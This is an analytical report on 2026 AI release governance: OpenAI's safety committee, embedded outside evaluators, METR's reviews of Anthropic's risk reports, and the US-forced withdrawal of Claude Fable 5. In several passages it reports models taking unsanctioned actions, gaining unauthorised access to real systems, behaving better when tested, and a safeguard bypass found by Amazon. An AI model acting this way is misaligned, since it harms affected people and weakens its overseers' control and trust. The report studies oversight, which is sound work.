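Nobody can check whether withholding a model prevented harm, but the commercial loss is easier to estimate. OpenAI announced the decision the day before DevDay, its conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI was giving up an update rather than its place in the market. Withholding a model that a company needed to catch up with a rival would be more impressive.

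The delay was also short. OpenAI said it would keep working with the same base model and try to fix the faults. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than seven weeks after the earliest date GPT-6.1 could have come out. By OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore lost several weeks' use of a somewhat better product, a loss that even a modest chance of serious harm could outweigh.

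### Can the committee act independently?

In early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain assessed the committee, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors on both boards may have to review a launch they have already supported in their other role. The agreements with the two states gave OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

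The vacancy did not last long. On September 9, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, would join both boards. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This arrangement appears to meet the states' condition. Christiano joined too late to take part in the decision on GPT-6 Astra, but before GPT-6.1 was cancelled.

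Directors who sit on both boards learn about product plans early, while a committee of outsiders might not hear of a model until its launch date was fixed. This is a weak reason for the other directors to hold both seats, because Kolter and Christiano can get most of the same information as observers, without having to vote on the company's commercial plans.

Financial ties also limit the directors' independence. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. The rule against considering shareholders' interests addresses this in principle, but outsiders can't see what a director has in mind when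 voting.

The committee's members also work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee may not need to repeat the company's tests, since it can demand more evidence and hold up a model until it arrives, as Kolter says it has done, but its members have to know what to ask for. The company wrote both the public system card for GPT-6 Astra, which alone contains more than 50 figures, and the internal report on safeguards, which includes details that OpenAI left out of the public version. Even two or three full-time analysts could rerun a test or talk to an employee who disagreed with the recommendation.

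OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its power over the company, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It is reasonable to keep some details of Astra's safeguards confidential, because a full account would help people defeat them, but that reason does not apply to the number of models the committee has reviewed, the dates of its formal requests or the length of the delays. The states' conditions require OpenAI to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain wants the first one to cover when and how the committee has used its powers. A regular report would be better evidence than testimony that became public only because of a lawsuit.

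### A Critical threshold without safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined Critical capability but did not list the safeguards that a Critical model would require. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain reports that it rated Astra Critical without updating the framework. OpenAI had also said it would review the framework at least once a year, but the document still dated from April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release either.

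The critics think OpenAI improvised when it chose measures such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption for the model. They also read the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused only parts of it.

In OpenAI's defence, nobody knew in April 2025 what the first Critical model would be like, and a detailed list written then might have required the wrong protections. The threshold also had an effect, since the possibility that Astra had crossed it was enough to cause a slowdown. On August 18 OpenAI promised to update the framework and adopt new safeguards.

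This defence is only partly convincing, because OpenAI lost the main benefit of setting a limit in advance. It decided within a few weeks both what the safeguards should be and whether they were good enough, while a valuable model was waiting for launch. It could have committed itself earlier without predicting the technology, for example by setting a maximum success rate for a team of skilled attackers who spend a fixed number of hours trying to get forbidden help from the model.

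The Preparedness Framework is also difficult to enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this second framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that it is narrower than the first. It applies mostly to models that people outside the company can use, and it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The staff review at the start of OpenAI's decision process is therefore largely a voluntary commitment.

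### Anthropic's withheld model and its withdrawn promise

A company can easily change such a promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to Axios, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones.

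The argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, and that its pause would not persuade them to slow down too. Both assumptions may be true, but a company in a race has an incentive to believe them either way. An internal board can correct for that only if its members have no stake in the race.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still withheld a model from general release. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which had strong cyber capabilities, only to approved organisations, as Kobie notes. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both staged their releases, but Anthropic initially restricted access to the whole model, while OpenAI restricted only GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous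 functions. Anthropic's approach protects better against jailbreaks, because attackers without access can't attempt them, but it also denies the model to people who would have used it for harmless work.

By August the two companies publicly differed over whether to slow down. Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to make this unnecessary, and days later OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so each had reason to worry about falling behind. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. A company can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks and remain a leading developer, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if a safety board demanded a year-long pause.

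## Outside evaluators who can publish but cannot stop a release

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices, with access to internal models and records. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with nearly as much access as an employee, although some people who now hold the title have much less. None of them can stop a release. They can only give the company their opinion and publish what it allows.

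Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its launch. The safety lab Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do damage while only the company is using it, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. The danger also depends on how closely the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

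### What the evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors can. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

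OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
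| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some lessons |

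OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays in publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

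Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

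The lack of Slack access matters because OpenAI staff reportedly discussed sycophancy on Slack before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. An evaluator who read only the formal test results would have missed that warning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they may not publish results about such models, so the public cannot hear from them about a serious fault until OpenAI has released the model. However, the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, since the committee has no known staff of its own to look for faults.

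### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published its next review five days after the October announcement, but it had done the work under older and much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept all of its conclusions.

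Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that its experience with training, together with its tests, makes a severe hidden fault in their aims very unlikely. If there were such a fault, it argues, monitoring and security measures might still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less sure of this last defence, and rates successful prevention as only "somewhat likely" for a hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

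METR's best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Good safeguards might also contain the next model, but that model will probably be more capable. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement in October was therefore weak grounds for releasing anything much stronger than the models it had considered.

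METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result from such methods is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods give a low-risk result in 95% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high, that result only reduces the chance of high risk from 10% to about 6.6%. If they gave a low-risk result in only 5% of the high-risk cases, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

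Since the reviewers had only the report, they could not check whether its descriptions were accurate, search for incidents that Anthropic had missed or run their own experiments. But the internal version contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of that monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

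### How narrow are narrow redactions?

The new terms had their first real test on November 5, when METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A large speedup could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

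That is a legitimate reason, particularly for anyone who worries about a race. It also shows that redactions made on "narrow" grounds can still remove a lot, since the most useful evidence about research speed is likely to be commercially sensitive. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what they are missing, but they still have to take the central findings largely on trust.

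The second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

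The public version contained nothing false, but a reader could reasonably have assumed a comfortable margin below 2. Only someone with access to the private version could see how small the margin was. Being able to publish that discrepancy gives an outside evaluator real power, even if Anthropic disagrees about what the numbers mean.

The assessments also gave others something to act on. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of a House of Commons committee, shows that Anthropic declined to give the committee the unredacted version. On December 4 the chair, Liam Byrne, asked again, this time for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential copy, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Its answer will show whether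 anyone besides METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence.

### The UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. OpenAI's own tests had been favourable. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But until the institute's report, people deciding whether to let Astra act on their systems had seen only OpenAI's results.

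Earlier publication would probably not have stopped the launch, since even a Critical rating had not. But OpenAI would have had to explain the conflicting results before customers relied on the model, and it might have limited what Astra could do without supervision. Cautious customers could have started with fewer permissions. If OpenAI already knew of the findings, earlier publication would mainly have informed the public. Otherwise, a delay of two or three weeks would have given its leadership better evidence for the release decision. Late findings are still useful for a hosted model such as Astra, but much less so for open weights.

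An earlier report by the institute suggests what publication can achieve. On August 4, it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, then its standard practice in cyber tests, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, alongside an independent report. Disclosure therefore changed the institute's own methods and prompted a detailed investigation, but the investigation took eleven weeks, far longer than a company may need to release a model.

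### Does the power to publish change decisions?

Some outside reviews have changed what companies do. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that anticipated them. This improved the report, which people may later use in decisions about a model, but it did not change a release.

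Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the review begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Without METR's request, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

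This kind of influence is hard to measure. A company that expects a critical report may fix a model, or quietly drop it, before the evaluators write anything. An outsider would see an uneventful review and might conclude that the evaluators had achieved nothing. A company may also publicly credit the evaluators with a change it had already planned.

To find out, the company could write down its provisional decision and its reasons before it sees the evaluators' findings, and leave a sealed copy with someone outside. After the release, it could publish the copy beside the final decision. Over 20 or 30 releases, people could count how often a decision changed and in which direction. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because the company might have decided well each time or ignored the evaluators. To tell which, the company could occasionally give the evaluators a model with a planted fault,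 and record whether they found it and what happened next.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to press an unwelcome finding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the job under the standards for financial auditors.

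Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive a dispute with one company. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose the access that makes its reports valuable. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides little independent evidence that they are safe.

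### The case for a power to stop

Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that his plan leaves out the three features that make bank supervision work. The bank can't punish a supervisor by withholding pay. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the sequence in advance. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator who works inside an AI company and has a right to publish is closer to an auditor, and an audit comes after the training run.

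The argument defines control strictly, as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. At present, companies build the models and decide what to do with them, while outside evaluators can only examine the models and warn of problems. A warning may persuade a company, but the company still makes the decision.

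They also want a stop authority that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, because until then nobody knows whether the order would reach the right engineers, whether they would obey it, or how long the shutdown would take. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A company could test a stop before an emergency by letting an outsider halt a group of its AI agents on an unannounced day and timing the response.

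Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the outsider a short, published list of actions to block, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment. Participating companies would pay into a common fund for the evaluators, so that no company paid its own evaluators. Concerns would pass from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

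The main drawback is that people who can block a release will sometimes block a safe one. Staff may also speak less freely to someone who can halt their project. Bank supervision is somewhat reassuring on the first point, since supervisors use their mild powers about a thousand times for each use of the strongest. But they also have a century of bank failures to learn from, so they know much better than AI evaluators when a strong response is justified. The paper acknowledges that the theories it cites do not prove that its measures would work for AI.

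### Two ways to give outsiders binding power

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and the government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any that failed. The government would make the value judgment, and the private regulators, which can pay enough to attract AI researchers, would do the technical work.

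Companies could choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators, which is feasible for common harms but much harder for rare ones. Suppose one regulator approves models that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and another approves models that each carry a 3% risk. After 20 approvals, the stricter regulator has an 82% chance of having had no catastrophes, and the laxer one still has a 54% chance. The government would need to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, so it would have to hire many of the experts that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

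A contract can also give outsiders binding power. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. The panel had no say over whether OpenAI could release a model, but its decision on AGI would have bound both companies.

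OpenAI would also gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to examine the evidence and object to a member who favoured the other. In a release decision, the company wants to launch and the people who might be harmed usually take no part in the negotiation, so a similar panel would need someone to argue on their behalf.

The panel has since lost most of its purpose. In April 2026, six months after creating it by contract, the two companies amended their agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch in September that AGI had arrived, no verdict from the panel could have ended those payments early. An evaluator whose power to stop a release came only from a contract with the developer could lose that power in the same way, which is why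 Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a contract as a starting point and think only a law would make the power last.

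## Government approval: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. None of the outside evaluators working with Anthropic or OpenAI can force a withdrawal. The government acted within about a day of hearing a warning, and it let both models return within three weeks. But it never published the standard it applied, and Anthropic reports that the government's testers later judged the original safeguards very strong.

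### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

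The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

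### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

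On Thursday, June 11, during a call with the White House about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials, who spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

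At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

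Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials say Anthropic knew that someone could bypass the safeguards, released Fable 5 anyway, and failed to take the problem seriously. The White House also said that Anthropic had earlier given access to its Mythos model to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without being threatened, and had never refused to deal with Amazon's finding.

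The two sides also disagree about whether the government had approved the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that the government had been notified several times and did not object. A formal procedure would have left a record of whether the government approved the release or merely did not object.

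### What the government tested before it reversed the order

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

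CAISI's verdict, if Anthropic reports it accurately, is awkward for the government because testers at the Commerce Department, which had forced the models off the market, thought well of the models' original safeguards. The order could still have been right, because even strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. CAISI's tests also could not show whether a foreign intelligence service might get access through an approved customer. The department says it assessed such "diversion risks" separately.

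In exchange for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, according to DW. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

### How GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra compare

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch and cites a source who said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

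CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them.

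GPT-6 Astra also went through a government review before its release on September 3. Altman told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long it took. OpenAI had delayed the model for several weeks but attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards.

| Model | What the government did | How long it took |
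|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Forced its withdrawal three days after launch | About a day from warning to shutdown, then 18 days until the controls ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Forced its withdrawal, then allowed approved organisations to use it | 14 days until the partial return |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release before launch | 13 days from limited to general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before launch and asked for no changes | Undisclosed; the executive order allows up to 30 days |

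The request to OpenAI was less disruptive than the order to Anthropic, because some customers could use GPT-5.6 throughout and nobody lost a product they had started to rely on. The process was also quicker, but two cases can't show that reviews before launch are generally faster than recalls. It may have been quicker partly because the government had some practice by late June and OpenAI had seen what might happen if it refused.

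### Whether the withdrawal was justified

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave users nothing new. It found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. If the bypass was the government's only concern, this is good evidence against the withdrawal, because taking one model offline prevents very little harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

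The government could reply that one gap in the safeguards suggests others. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a broader bypass had given users access to those abilities, the damage could have been severe. And since Anthropic had kept the model's weights private, a pause was easy to reverse.

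That reply supports a short pause better than a long one. Suppose that leaving the model online carried a 2% chance of harm as large as 500 days of its benefits. The expected harm would equal ten days of benefits, which would justify taking the model offline for three days to check Amazon's finding, but not for 19 days. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other models by the evening of June 12, so CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within days.

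One official gave a different reason for keeping the model offline. According to a report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official said the government's national security systems first needed strengthening, which might take a few weeks. But those systems would have needed the same strengthening on June 9. If this was the real reason, the government should have objected before the launch, when it already had access to the safeguards and knew the release date.

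Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company. The government has evidently been less strict since then. It cleared GPT-5.6, whose flagship version, Sol, failed to refuse many disallowed cyber requests in OpenAI's later jailbreak tests. Officials may have trusted OpenAI's other safeguards or thought Sol was less dangerous than Fable 5, but outsiders can't tell which because the government hasn't published a threshold.

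### Who could influence the decision

A call from a well-connected Amazon executive was enough to start the withdrawal. Deliberate sabotage is less likely because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had something to lose. But a competitor could raise an alarm in the same way. A published test would give officials a basis for dismissing a weak complaint, however important the caller.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Anthropic's earlier conflicts with the government also led some people to speculate that the government was targeting the company. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and in February the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk. Some remarks to Axios lend support to this suspicion. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested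 that the solution might be a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

The White House said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. The treatment of GPT-5.6 partly supports this, since the government also restricted OpenAI, which had recently signed a contract with the Pentagon. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after its launch. Officials may have been worried about both companies' models but treated Anthropic more harshly because they disliked dealing with it.

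Financial ties could create a further conflict of interest, because a government that owned part of one developer would profit from that company's launches and from its rivals' delays. In July, Altman disputed reports that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, saying they contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

### An export law used as a safety law

The withdrawal meets much of Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of accountability. Lutnick signed the letter, it has a date, and it showed that the government could stop a model. But there is no number that someone else can check, such as a test score or a risk limit. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so the public learned about them from Anthropic and from leaks.

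The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the department had never before treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated online access to the models as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

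Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. It let the government restrict foreigners, but an American criminal could have exploited the same bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, it could have kept Fable 5 online for US citizens while cutting off allied governments and some of its own engineers. The order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic could not make that distinction and took the model offline for everyone.

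### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. It says no single step created a licensing system, but a company that has seen the government remove a rival's product will treat the next request as an order. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one president holding this power in secret and warns that he could give his own party early access to a model before an election.

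The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had a green light, an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That position is consistent with the executive order but hard to reconcile with the order to Anthropic. It also makes the government less accountable, because officials can influence a release and then deny responsibility for it.

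In one way, the present arrangement is worse for companies than a licence. A licence normally sets out the conditions a company must meet and gives some protection to companies that meet them. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5 with the government and still had to withdraw it three days after launch.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, combined with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

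A statute would still need a technical standard. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on added capability. Such a scale could separate the factual question of how severe a jailbreak is from the value judgment of when to withdraw a model. But the companies should not also choose the score that triggers a withdrawal, because they sell the models.

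### The argument against any preclearance

Others think the government should not review models before release at all, because any wait slows development and helps competitors abroad. Trump shared some of this concern, and in May he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The Next Web reports in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. OpenAI complied with the request on GPT-5.6, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the default, since it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

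The effect of a review depends heavily on its length. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than that gap, while a 30-day review would have taken up about half of it. The actual delay can be shorter than the review, because the government can test a model while the company finishes its own checks. A review also delays public access more than research, because the company can keep using the model internally. That weakens the argument that reviews slow development, but it also means the review does little about the risks of internal use.

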